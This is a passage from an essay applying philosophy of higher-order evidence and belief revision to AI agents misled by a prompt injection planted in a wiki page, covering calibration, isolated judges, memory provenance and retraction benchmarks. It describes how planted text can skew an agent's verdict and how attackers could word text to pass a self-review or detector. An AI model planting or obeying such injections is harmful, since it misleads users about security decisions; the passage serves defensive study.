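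Evidence that an agent's reasoning is impaired differs from an ordinary undercutting defeater, which changes what the agent's other evidence supports. Christensen imagines a juror with overwhelming evidence that a man called Jocko is a murderer. If the juror learns that Jocko has an identical twin, the evidence no longer points to Jocko, and the juror can reason from all of it in the normal way. If the juror learns instead that somebody has slipped him a drug that distorts judgements about explanations, the evidence still points to Jocko as strongly as before, but the juror can't trust his own assessment of it. Christensen argues that the juror must then bracket some of his reasons, which means setting them aside, at least to some extent, even though they may be perfectly good.

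Bracketing rules out using an answer as evidence that the reasoning behind it was unaffected. The volunteer can't argue that his answer is correct, that the drug would almost certainly have made it wrong, and that he must therefore be immune. Every premise is true if he is immune, but the drugged people he watched on video, who confidently defended absurd answers, could have argued the same way. The misled agent could also do so, concluding that the hidden line hadn't affected it because its verdict was right.

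### Lowering confidence to match reliability

Bracketing leaves open what the agent's credence should be. On calibration views, it should match the agent's expected reliability, meaning how often reasoning in this condition reaches the right answer. The estimate has to be independent of the reasoning in doubt, or the agent could again use that reasoning to argue that it is immune. For the drugged volunteer, this would give a credence of about 0.2. Christensen reports that some people he has asked accept 0.2, some insist on full confidence, and others fall in between.

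Suppose that in a quarter of runs with a line like this one in the context, the model makes the same kind of mistake as the misled agent. Neither agent can tell which kind of run it is in, so each should have a credence of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 in the fix. Developers could check such a figure by testing the model on questions with known answers.

Lowering confidence to match expected reliability is a better policy than ignoring the doubt. If verdicts reached under this doubt are right 70% of the time, an agent that always puts 0.9 on its verdict has an average squared error of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 to everything. Putting 0.7 on each verdict reduces the error to 0.21. An agent that reasoned carefully does worse under this policy, because it gives up a credence of 0.9 that its evidence supported. Christensen accepts this kind of loss, which he calls "epistemically regrettable".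 He thinks even a perfect reasoner should become less confident after getting strong but misleading evidence of having been drugged.

A calibration view must also specify which verdict gets the 0.7. Christensen discusses two principles that Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz named Guess Calibration and Evidential Calibration. Guess Calibration applies the agent's reliability to the verdict it reached, so both agents end at 0.7. Evidential Calibration, which Sliwa and Horowitz endorse, applies that reliability to the verdict the agent's evidence favours. The misled agent's evidence favours "not fixed", so its credence in the fix should be 0.3. That seems a fairer judgement of an agent that misread a report, but the agent can't apply the principle correctly without first noticing its mistake.

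Calibration also depends on a reliability figure that few developers will have. The rate at which a model obeys injections is a poor substitute, because in the INFUSE benchmark a model that resisted most injections still did much worse on its tasks when they were present. The figure should probably come only from runs in which the model noticed the injection, since those runs may be less affected than the others.

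### Believing what the evidence supports

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that higher-order evidence can't always make a belief irrational. Her argument concerns the rules that make beliefs rational. If the climber used a valid rule of logic to infer that her anchor was sound, the rule is still valid at high altitude and still supports the belief. If evidence of hypoxia also requires her to give up the belief, she is subject to two conflicting rules.

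Lasonen-Aarnio considers three responses to this problem. The first is to accept that the climber faces a dilemma and will be irrational whatever she does, but then it is hard to explain why giving up the belief is the better choice. The second is to replace all the rules with one "Über-rule" that gives the right response to every possible situation. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that anybody could write such a rule down in finite form or use it for guidance. The third is to add a meta-rule that determines which rule takes priority. But the climber could also get evidence that the meta-rule is wrong, or that she has misapplied it, and would then need another rule above that one.

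Lasonen-Aarnio finds none of these satisfactory and concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has strong evidence that it isn't. On this view, the careful agent may keep its credence of 0.9. The misled agent should have a credence of 0.1, and was already irrational before it found the hidden line. The view correctly traces the misled agent's error to its misreading of the report. But it doesn't help either agent decide what to do, because both think they are already following the evidence.

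Lasonen-Aarnio concedes that someone who ignores evidence of impairment is "unreasonable", because their dispositions are bad for acquiring knowledge or true belief. This concession matters for AI agents because a developer chooses a disposition that will operate in thousands of runs. The agent will reason carefully in some runs and be misled in others, so the developer has little use for a standard of rationality that only the careful runs meet.

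Conee holds in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her argument, and Skipper offers another reply in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*. Christensen had already considered the Über-rule. He allows that one might exist, but compares it to a moral rule that weighs promises against suffering. Having such a rule, he says, wouldn't show that promises don't matter in themselves.

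### Keeping the conclusion while doubting the grounds

If the careful agent may keep its credence of 0.9, it still has to believe something about its own reasoning. A view called level-splitting lets it believe that 4.2 fixes the flaw while also believing that its evidence probably doesn't support this. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while believing that it isn't rational to believe it.

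The best case for allowing an agent to hold a belief it also considers irrational comes from an example by Allen Coates, which Steglich-Petersen quotes at length in *Higher-Order Defeat and Doxastic Resilience*. Watson studies a crime scene and correctly works out that the butler is guilty. Holmes judges only the quality of Watson's reasoning, never whether the conclusion is true, and on this rare occasion he mistakenly calls the conclusion irrational. Watson has good evidence against the butler and good reason to believe Holmes. Holmes's remark doesn't suggest that the butler is innocent, so Coates thinks Watson can rationally believe both that the butler is guilty and that this conclusion is irrational.

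Leon's *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* examines a case that Sophie Horowitz uses to object to level-splitting. Sam, a detective, works through the night and concludes that Lucy is a thief. His partner then tells him that his late-night reasoning is usually sloppy. If Sam splits levels, he remains confident that Lucy is a thief while thinking that his evidence probably doesn't point to her. He must then conclude that his evidence is misleading and that he reached the truth by luck. But that evidence is his only reason to think Lucy is guilty.

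An agent that splits levels would tell its user both that 4.2 fixes the flaw and that the evidence it has read probably doesn't show this. The user could do little with that advice. Christensen later argued in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that typical cases are irrational for some reason other than the akrasia itself. Watson's case may be a good candidate for rational akrasia, because Holmes's criticism isn't evidence about whether the butler did it. The case of the hidden line is different, because an agent that has dismissed a genuine report is more likely to be wrong about the fix.

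### Doubt without a direction

Steglich-Petersen proposes a less awkward way to keep the credence. Doubt about one's reasoning can lower a credence's resilience, meaning its resistance to change from new evidence, without changing its level. A credence of 0.5 in heads is reasonable before anyone tosses a possibly biased coin. It is still 0.5 after 90 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, but five heads in a row should then change it much less than they would have at the start.

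He applies this to a voter, Ava, who has a credence of 0.7 that the next US president will be a Democrat. She doubts that she has weighed a large body of evidence correctly, but she has no idea whether 0.7 is too high or too low, so she has no reason to change it. Similarly, someone could hold a credence of 0.9 while being only 0.3 confident that 0.9 is the right figure, as long as no other figure looks more likely to be right.

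This only works if the evidence doesn't indicate which way the error goes. When it does, which Steglich-Petersen calls a lopsided case, the credence itself has to change. Injections are often lopsided, because attackers usually want a particular result. The line about spam could only have made the agent too confident in the fix, so on Steglich-Petersen's account the credence should come down from 0.9. His proposal suits an agent that finds a block of distracting nonsense in its context. Even then, as he acknowledges in a note, a high credence has more room to be too high than too low.

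It is also unclear whether resilience adds anything beyond the level of credence. Steglich-Petersen borrows an example in which someone remembers a woman's name as Sarah and then hears a person who is 95% reliable call her Kate. If the first person's memory is 99% reliable, the credence in "Sarah" falls from 0.99 to 0.84. If it is 90% reliable, the credence falls from 0.90 to 0.32. In both cases the odds shrink by a factor of 19, from 99 to 5.2 and from 9 to 0.47, so the second drop in credence is larger only because the credence started lower.

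Forster (2026), in *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat*, appears to raise a related objection, called "normative over-determination". If Bayes's rule governs how a credence responds to new evidence, it already determines how far the credence should move, so a separate requirement to move more readily is either redundant or in conflict with the rule. The coin avoids this problem because its unknown bias is a further hypothesis that the tosses can test. An agent could likewise treat "I misread the exploit report" as a hypothesis. Its credence would then fall to 0.1 when it learned that the report concerns 4.2, but giving that hypothesis a weight of 25% had already lowered the credence to 0.7.

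Donskov argues in a thesis that losing resilience can still affect rational decisions. An agent with a shaky 0.9 has more reason to reread the exploit report before installing 4.2 than one with a firm 0.9.

### Checking in the same context

If the agent reviews its own reasoning to find out whether the hidden line affected it, that line and anything it wrote under the line's influence will still be in its context. According to Schneier on Security, AI systems can't verify their own integrity because the verification uses the same corrupted mechanisms. Schoenfield (2022) describes the general problem. In her sense, doubting a capacity means asking whether one can defend relying on it without relying on it, so someone who doubts perception can't answer the doubt with beliefs formed by looking. A second review, meant to check the agent's first, is open to the same doubt.

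The review may still be useful. Suppose that in tests, the model reports on review that the injection didn't affect it after 95% of its correct verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. That report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and raises the agent's credence that its verdict is correct from 0.70 to 0.73. Asking again would add less, since the second answer will mostly repeat the first. A review that finds a specific mistake is more useful. If the agent notices that the exploit report contains the string "4.2", a simple program can confirm that the string is there.

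The 95% and 80% figures justify trusting the check because they come from outside the context under suspicion. But they only help if the tests resemble the attack. An attacker who expects a review can plant text that also answers the review question, and then the figures no longer apply.

The regress may also matter less in practice than it seems. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that an agent can have evidence that it has evidence of an error without this making the error likely, so doubts can become too remote to affect what the agent should believe. But she also describes an extreme case, in which a reasoner learns that they are almost certain to make a mistake whatever they conclude. She thinks no response to that would be rational, so an agent in that position needs someone or something else to do the reasoning.

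### Starting again without the page

In Christensen's drug case, a friend who knows about the coffee but didn't drink it has no reason to doubt the same answer. A developer can get a similar check on an AI agent's answer by running a fresh copy of the model on the release notes and the exploit report, without the wiki. The copy has the same abilities, but its input does not include the hidden line.

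The restart should go back to the point before the agent opened the wiki. Deleting the page from the transcript isn't enough, because the page may have influenced the agent's later searches and notes. Something must also stop the fresh copy from opening the wiki again. The restart removes only the text that the agent judges should go, so if the tracker page contained a second injection that the agent missed, the restart will load it again.

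A fresh copy of the agent can inherit the error through a summary of the old context. Schneier on Security warns that a summary of a conversation will include the injection, while clearing the history loses all the context. The error can persist even if the summary contains none of the attacker's words. The misled agent might summarize its work as "Release notes confirm the fix; one exploit report, about 4.1, not relevant." A detector would find nothing wrong with this sentence, and a fresh copy that trusted it would return to 0.9. A summary can also leave out the exploit report altogether. It is safer to carry over the user's request and the original documents, and to leave out everything the agent wrote after opening the wiki. This requires rereading the documents and keeping a record of where each item came from.

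An agent can also prepare before it reads anything risky. Christensen describes a scientist who judges on Sunday that a certain experimental result would strongly support a hypothesis. On Monday she gets the result and learns that somebody has drugged her coffee. She might still rely on Sunday's judgement if she could be certain that the drug hadn't distorted her memory of it. An agent can avoid relying on memory by writing down, before it opens any outside page, how much an exploit report on the tracker should count, and saving the note where later text can't change it. The note would protect how the agent weighs a report, but it wouldn't have stopped the misled agent from misreading the version number.

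### A judge that never reads the page

Xiang and colleagues propose giving certain security decisions to a model that sees only narrow, structured records. They think written rules alone can't handle these decisions, because whether an action is justified often depends on the task. In their example, an agent calls a billing service, gets an error because the address no longer exists, and proposes switching to a new one. A program can't easily tell whether the new address serves the user's task or brings in a risky source of data. A model might be able to, but if it reads the raw error page, an attacker can plant text there for it to read.

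So the judge would see a typed list of the steps taken so far and the proposed change, and would decide only whether to allow that change. Xiang and colleagues note that some existing defences lack this restriction. AgentArmor, for example, tracks data flows by having a model read raw outside text, which leaves that model open to attack. They also acknowledge that withholding outside text can cause problems. A defence called PFI replaces it with placeholders, and the agent may then struggle to act on what remains or lack information it needs. Xiang and colleagues don't promise formal guarantees, but aim to make low-effort attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources.

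The proposal concerns actions, but it could be adapted to the question about 4.2. For each tracker report, a program could record the version it names, its date and whether the exploit worked. A judge that saw those fields would have a good chance of catching the misled agent's error. But if the misled agent fills in the record itself, it will enter "4.1" as the version, and the judge will accept it.

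In a related proposal from the same paper, the model lists every instruction it is about to follow, so that a program can trace each one to its origin by matching the text. That should expose a command to send project files. The line about spam is harder to catch because it is a false statement of fact and contains no instruction to list.

### Asking a person

Some questions need a person even if nobody has tampered with anything. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, which no model can define without knowing what the user means. They also describe a coding agent that reads a bug report whose steps for reproducing the fault include downloading and running a program from the internet. The step looks relevant, but the developer should decide whether to take the risk. They note, however, that human developers blindly follow such instructions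 too. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of having an agent, so Xiang and colleagues suggest settling as much as possible at the start of a task.

A person who hasn't read the hidden line can be a good judge of the two agents' evidence, but only if that evidence reaches them intact. If the misled agent writes, "The release notes confirm the fix and the only contrary report is about 4.1. Shall I upgrade?", the user will probably agree. When it asks, the agent should say that it has already found an injection and attach the full exploit report so the user can see which version it names.

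## Undoing conclusions drawn before the warning

A warning often arrives after the agent has drawn conclusions from the page. Suppose that on Monday the agent read on the wiki that version 4.2 fixes the flaw and that the fix works with the default settings. It also read about the fix in the release notes, which are on a separate site. It concluded that the user could upgrade and could remove a firewall rule that had been shielding the old version. It told the user both things and saved a note of each. On Tuesday it learns that an attacker may have written parts of the wiki.

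The agent has to work out which of its conclusions depended on the wiki page and how well supported each one is without it. Reading the wiki more sceptically from now on won't correct them, because the agent is relying on its notes, and the notes don't mention the wiki. It could wrongly leave the notes alone because nothing in them looks suspicious, or throw out everything it concluded on Monday, including the upgrade advice, which the release notes still support.

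### Giving up a premise without denying it

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard logical theory of belief change, known by their initials as AGM, in 1985. The theory treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything the sentences logically imply. Revision adds a new sentence and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction removes a sentence without adding its negation, so an agent that contracts by "4.2 fixes the flaw" then believes neither that sentence nor its negation. A test in which the exploit still worked would justify revision, but a warning about the wiki justifies at most contraction.

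Removing one belief usually means removing others. If the agent believes that the wiki reports a fix and that whatever the wiki reports is true, it can't stop believing that the fix exists and keep both beliefs, because together they imply it. AGM's method, which aims to lose as little as possible, is to find the largest subsets of the beliefs that don't imply the unwanted one, select the subsets the agent would most like to keep, and retain what those have in common. Here the choice is easy because the warning gives the agent reason to doubt that the wiki is accurate, but not that it reports a fix.

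AGM doesn't settle whether an agent that gives up a belief should also give up the conclusions it drew from it. Suppose the agent contracts by "whatever the wiki reports is true". AGM then permits it to either drop or keep "4.2 fixes the flaw", because a set of sentences can contain that conclusion with nothing to support it. The set doesn't record that the agent believed one sentence because of another.

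### A record of reasons

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system keeps such a record. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their memory system for AI agents as a descendant of it. Doyle's system labels each belief IN if the agent currently holds it and OUT if it doesn't. OUT doesn't mean false, since the negation of a belief is a separate entry with its own label. Each belief has a list of justifications. A justification lists beliefs that must be IN for it to work, and can also list beliefs that must be OUT. An undercutting defeater belongs among the beliefs that must be OUT. For example, the wiki supports the fix as long as "the wiki is compromised" is OUT.

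The agent's beliefs from Monday would look like this:

| Belief | Justifications on record | Monday | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wiki is compromised | None until the warning arrives | OUT | IN |
| 4.2 fixes the flaw | (a) The wiki says so, provided "the wiki is compromised" is OUT; (b) the release notes say so | IN | IN |
| The fix works with default settings | The wiki says so, provided "the wiki is compromised" is OUT | IN | OUT |
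| The user can upgrade | 4.2 fixes the flaw | IN | IN |
| The user can remove the firewall rule | 4.2 fixes the flaw, and the fix works with default settings | IN | OUT |

The warning changes "the wiki is compromised" to IN. This invalidates justification (a) for the fix and the only justification for the claim about default settings. If the program had been relying on (a), it now suspends the fix, the settings claim and both pieces of advice, because the support for all four depended on the wiki. Then it rechecks the suspended beliefs. Justification (b) is still valid, so the fix returns to IN, and so does the upgrade advice that depends on it. The settings claim has no valid justification, so it goes OUT, along with the advice about the firewall.

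The agent should therefore tell the user to go ahead with the upgrade but put the firewall rule back. If the warning turns out to be false, "the wiki is compromised" returns to OUT, and the program restores the two lost beliefs without rereading anything because it kept their justifications.

Agents with long-term memory also need Doyle's treatment of circular support. Suppose that early on Tuesday, before the warning, the agent found its own note saying that the fix works with default settings and recorded the note as further support for that claim. The claim and the note now support each other. A program that only checked whether each belief had some working justification would keep both after the agent stopped relying on the wiki. Doyle's system requires each chain of support to end in something outside the loop, so it marks both OUT.

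The labels are coarse, however. With the earlier numbers, the warning cuts the wiki's likelihood ratio from 19 to 1.5. If the release notes are independent of the wiki and have a likelihood ratio of 9, the agent's credence in the fix should fall from 0.99 to 0.93, but the label is IN at both values.

The record also omits evidence that the agent never looked for. If the agent didn't open the issue tracker on Monday because the wiki sounded confident, the tracker won't appear in any justification, so relabelling won't reveal the omission. After a late warning, the agent should reconsider where it stopped searching as well as what it concluded.

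### Why a raised credence resists the warning

Probabilities can express the drop from 0.99 to 0.93, but the usual rule for updating them handles late warnings poorly. Weisberg argued in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009) that this problem is inherent in the rule.

Richard Jeffrey devised the rule in question, Jeffrey conditionalization, for experiences that make a claim more probable without making it certain. The agent first sets its new credence in the claim. It then works out its credence in everything else, A, from its old conditional credences:

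new credence in A = (old credence in A if the claim is true × new credence in the claim) + (old credence in A if the claim is false × new credence that it is false)

The rule is rigid, meaning that it leaves credences conditional on the claim, and on its negation, unchanged. If A was independent of the claim before the update, both conditional credences in A equal the old credence in A, so the new credence in A does too. So if a claim and its potential defeater start out independent, they stay independent.

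In the wiki example, the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 in the fix and 0.1 that an attacker controls the page, and it treats the two as independent. The table compares applying Jeffrey's rule to the fix alone with the distribution the agent needs.

| Possibility | Before reading | After raising the fix to 0.95 by Jeffrey's rule | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix real, page sound | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.90 |
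| Fix real, page compromised | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| No fix, page sound | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| No fix, page compromised | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| **Credence in the fix if the agent then learns of the compromise** | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Both distributions give a credence of 0.95 in the fix, and they differ only when the warning comes. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent's credence in the fix stays at 0.095/0.1, or 0.95, even after the warning makes the agent certain that an attacker controls the page.

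If the agent had updated only on the more cautious claim that the page reads "fixed", as the source models do, it could have handled this warning, but that claim can be undermined too. Weisberg is addressing people who think that any belief based on experience can meet a defeater. In his example, someone sees what looks like a red jellybean and then notices that the lights are tinted red. Retreating to "it looks red" deals with the lights, but it doesn't help if a neurology lab phones to say that this person is a poor judge of their own colour experiences. An AI agent can also be wrong about what a page reads, for example if a compromised browsing tool altered the text on the way.

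Weisberg also considers letting background beliefs determine what a person updates on, so that someone who already knows about the tinted lights would learn only that the jellybean looks red. But then the order of events matters when it shouldn't. A person who sees the jellybean first becomes confident that it is red and stays confident after noticing the lights, while a person who notices the lights first never becomes confident, although both have seen the same things. Similarly, an agent warned on Monday morning would end up with a different credence from one warned on Tuesday.

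### What the replies change

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, replaces the rule. On his account, what an experience teaches depends on a background theory. If the page is sound, the agent has learned that 4.2 fixes the flaw, and if the page is compromised, it has learned nothing about the fix. The agent updates separately under each theory and weights the results by how likely it thought each theory was. That gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and if the agent later finds that the page is compromised, its credence goes back to 0.5. (Gallow's own example, a red cube under a trick light, happens to use the same numbers.)

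This is different from learning the single sentence "if the page is sound, 4.2 fixes the flaw". An agent that updated on that sentence would raise its credence in a compromise from 0.10 to 0.18, although nothing it read was suspicious. Gallow shows that such an agent can be exploited. A bookmaker could sell it a bet that the page is sound for $99 and buy the bet back for $90 afterwards, whichever answer the page gave.

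Gallow's first version of the rule overcorrects, because nothing the agent reads can change its credence in the background theories. Reading a wildly implausible claim should raise some suspicion, so Gallow adds a factor for how well each theory predicted what the agent read.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, keeps Jeffrey's rule but objects to how Weisberg applies it. Applying the rule to the fix alone implies that nothing else relevant happened to the agent's beliefs. The agent has then become more confident with no view about why. For all it believes, the cause could have been a page, a rumour or a lapse of rationality, so Huber thinks it has no reason to react to news about one possible cause. If the agent does have a view about the cause, then the defeater either belongs in the input to the rule or was never independent of the claim. In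 both cases the puzzle goes away.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, develops the option of including the defeater in the input. Reading the page sets the agent's credence in all four possibilities at once, as in the last column of the table, and the agent then uses Jeffrey's rule to update its other credences. The rule is still rigid, but the input already links the fix to the compromise before the agent applies the rule.

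Weisberg accepts that this gives the right results, but objects that the inputs would have to be very detailed because there are a great many potential defeaters. More seriously, he thought the rule itself was supposed to fill in those details. Miller answers that no version of conditionalization ever did that. The rule takes credences as its input, and a visual experience isn't a credence, so something outside the rule always has to determine what was learned from the experience. In a later paper, *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, Miller argues, as Huber had, that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's.

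Cassell (2019), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and the Undermining Problem for Bayesianism*, argues that rigid rules can accommodate undercutting once the model of the agent includes the higher-order beliefs that people in Weisberg's cases must have. Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, argues that the case against Jeffrey conditionalization fails. This matters, Lange observes, because the rule would have a much narrower range if it didn't apply to evidence open to undermining.

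When the warning comes, an AI agent's beliefs must already connect the fix with the condition of the wiki. Gallow, Huber and Miller agree on this, and the source models also require it. It matters more to the agent than whether Jeffrey's rule survives.

### Storing evidence instead of verdicts

This debate suggests a practical lesson for AI agents, though none of these philosophers draws it. An agent can recompute its conclusions after a warning if it has stored its evidence with provenance, but not if it has stored only the conclusions.

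Suppose two agents each have a note that reads "4.2 fixes the flaw, 95%". The first agent got its 95% from the wiki, and the second got it by running a test whose result was 19 times more likely if the fix was real than if it wasn't. After the warning, the first should drop to 60% and the second should stay at 95%. If they have only their notes, neither agent can tell which case it is in, and any discount that is right for one will be wrong for the other. They are in much the same position as the reasoner in Huber's reply, who has become more confident but doesn't know why.

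Global updating requires an agent to keep its evidence. Gallow points out that with ordinary evidence, a reasoner could keep only its latest credences and get the same results. But when the meaning of the evidence depends on a background theory, his rule requires the reasoner to keep all its evidence, or the order in which it learned things will affect the result. Keeping it all is more realistic for software than for people, though an agent with a long history would have a lot to recompute.

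A useful entry would record the text the agent read, where and when the agent read it, and which conclusions the agent drew from it. The time can matter because if an outsider had editing rights to the wiki only in October, the agent can still give full weight to a page it read in September. Security software that tracks tainted content from one tool to the next could supply part of this record. The agent also needs to know whom it told about its conclusions, because revising its own credence doesn't help a user who has already removed the firewall rule.

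### What models do when support is withdrawn

An agent with a complete record still has to use it correctly, which is surprisingly hard for language models. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models a question and some evidence, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked the question again. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the context.

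The simplest task has three candidates with scores, one of whom has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has it. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The right answer is B, and it stays B after the experimenters withdraw B's priority, because B also has the highest score. In the other version, the candidate with priority doesn't have the highest score, so withdrawing priority should change the answer.

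All ten models were almost perfectly accurate before the withdrawal. Afterwards, their average accuracy was 93.1% where the answer should change and 46.7% where it should stay the same. The models differed widely where the answer should stay the same, with OLMo-3-7B right 0.2% of the time and Qwen3-32B 97.8%. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-14B scored 17.1% and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 29.2%.

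Park and colleagues also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, the model works out where somebody is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO, it decides whether a conclusion follows from premises in ordinary English. In ProofWriter, the closest of the three to the wiki example, it decides whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Suppose blue people are quiet, kind people are quiet, and Anne is both blue and kind. If "Anne is blue" is withdrawn, "Anne is quiet" still follows because she is kind. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last two columns show results when the models wrote a brief reason before their second answer.

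| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The high scores in cases where the answer should change are weaker evidence than they look, because the new answer in FOLIO and ProofWriter is always "Unknown". A model that answered "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of these cases right without reassessing anything. Models also started with low scores on these two datasets, so some of their later errors are ordinary mistakes in logic. The selection task gives the clearest evidence because the models started at 100% on it.

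Reasoning before answering helped on all four tasks where the answer should stay the same, and the models' written reasons show the errors that remained. In one selection problem, candidate S lost priority but still had the top score, 837. Gemma3-27B chose X as having "the highest score at 774", apparently treating the withdrawal of S's priority as the removal of S. In a ProofWriter problem where the right answer had become "Unknown", Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" but then answered "False", mistaking an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

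Telling the models to reconsider had little effect. Park and colleagues tried thirteen instructions on five of the models. Some told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep its earlier answer if that evidence still supported it. When the models answered without reasoning, these targeted instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points in cases where the earlier answer should stay, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful. On FOLIO, the targeted instructions slightly lowered accuracy.

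Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of the task, worked far better. When the answer should stay the same, it raised the five models' average accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on candidate selection. But little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Models trained only on candidate selection gained an average of 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. When the answer should change, average accuracy on FOLIO fell by 3.6 points. Training on all four datasets in turn produced gains across them. Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence or the patterns of particular tasks, and the weak transfer makes the second explanation quite plausible.

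In this experiment, the user names the exact item to withdraw, and the model should then give it no weight. A warning of tampering may not identify the bad sentence, and it usually leaves the source with some weight. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026, with at most 32 billion parameters. So the figures don't show how a leading agent would respond to the news about the wiki, but they do show that a model can react to the loss of one reason without checking the others. This behavior would make it even easier to suppress a true claim by planting an obvious injection, because an attacker would need to tamper with only one of several supporting pages.

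### Memories that later events invalidate

In Park and colleagues' experiment, somebody tells the model what to withdraw, but an agent reviewing its own notes usually has to notice that one of them no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios embedded in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, but never says that the cycling has stopped.

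Chao and colleagues tested models on each scenario with three kinds of question. They asked directly whether the old belief still held. They also asked questions that assumed it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. Finally, they made ordinary requests, such as planning the week's commute, that a model could answer well only by applying the new information. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%.

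Gemini's scores varied widely with the kind of question. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old belief, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognized that the belief was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly, but it resisted only 30% of the questions that assumed the belief was still true. When the change had to spread from one fact to another, as from the leg to the commute, those scores fell to 69% and 14%. An agent with the same weakness might agree that its note about default settings is unreliable, but later answer the question "Since the default settings are fine, how do I remove the firewall rule?" without challenging the assumption.

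Memory systems can also fail after retrieving the right information. Chao and colleagues studied LightMem, which searches for related entries whenever new information arrives. It found the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so the old and new versions both stayed in memory. CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, selects which older entries to retire as soon as new information arrives, and also checks entries about related parts of the user's life. It raised the overall score of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain on the first two kinds of question. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

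These scenarios involve changed circumstances, not tampering. The memory of cycling was true when the assistant stored it, but a poisoned memory may never have been true. The broken leg is also evidence against cycling to work, whereas a warning about the wiki is not evidence against the fix. Both tasks still require following a change in one stored belief to the others that rest on it.

Wang and colleagues' system, PACMI, carries out that step the way Doyle's did, with explicit links between memories. When new evidence replaces an entry, the system deletes nothing, but it marks any claim the entry supported as needing verification and any decision based on that claim as historical only. On a test of 300 questions, it answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. A rival system that had a language model rewrite old entries in place got only 42% of questions about the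 past right, because it had overwritten the answers. An agent that rewrote its notes after a warning would have the same problem if the warning proved false.

Spreading changes along the links contributed less to the headline figure than a separate check for questions that assume something outdated. When Wang and colleagues stopped the spreading, errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). When they removed the check, errors on questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each test case had only six memories, and the model could see five entries at once, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. Following links may matter more for an agent with thousands of notes.

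Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, and they describe inferring them from raw memory text as an unsolved problem. They say the work still needs an experiment comparing hand-made links with links that a language model infers, and with links that contain errors at known rates.

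## What later clean-looking inputs can restore

Suppose the agent has discounted the wiki page, told the user to put the firewall rule back and flagged its own notes. Over the next week, it reads ten more pages of the same wiki and finds nothing wrong. The agent might naturally trust the wiki a little more after each page and treat the episode as closed after the tenth.

How much the ten pages should restore depends on what the agent wants to know:

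- Can it rely on the next page it opens?
- Is the wiki sound now?
- Was "fixed in 4.2", which it read on Monday, true?

The answers can differ. An attacker who still controls the wiki may leave the next page unaltered because they have no stake in its subject. If the maintainers removed the attacker on Wednesday, the wiki is sound now, but Monday's sentence is still as doubtful as it was.

### How fast suspicion should fall

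The wiki's present condition is the easiest of these to calculate. Let L be the chance that a compromised source produces a clean-looking input, divided by the chance that a sound source does. By Bayes's rule, each clean-looking input multiplies the odds of compromise by L:

odds of compromise after n clean-looking inputs = starting odds × Lⁿ

This assumes that the source's condition stays the same throughout, and that for a source in a given condition, one clean-looking input doesn't make the next more likely to look clean.

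After the alarm in the running example, the odds of compromise were 4:1. Suppose the target is a probability below 5%, which means odds below 1:19. The number of clean-looking pages the agent needs to reach it depends almost entirely on L.

| L | Clean-looking pages needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 85 |
| 0.99 | 431 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

The detector in the example misses 10% of compromised pages and passes 97.5% of sound ones, which gives an L of about 0.10. Applying that L to every page in a run from one source is too optimistic, because an attacker whose wording got past the detector once can use similar wording again. The second pass would then add very little evidence to the first.

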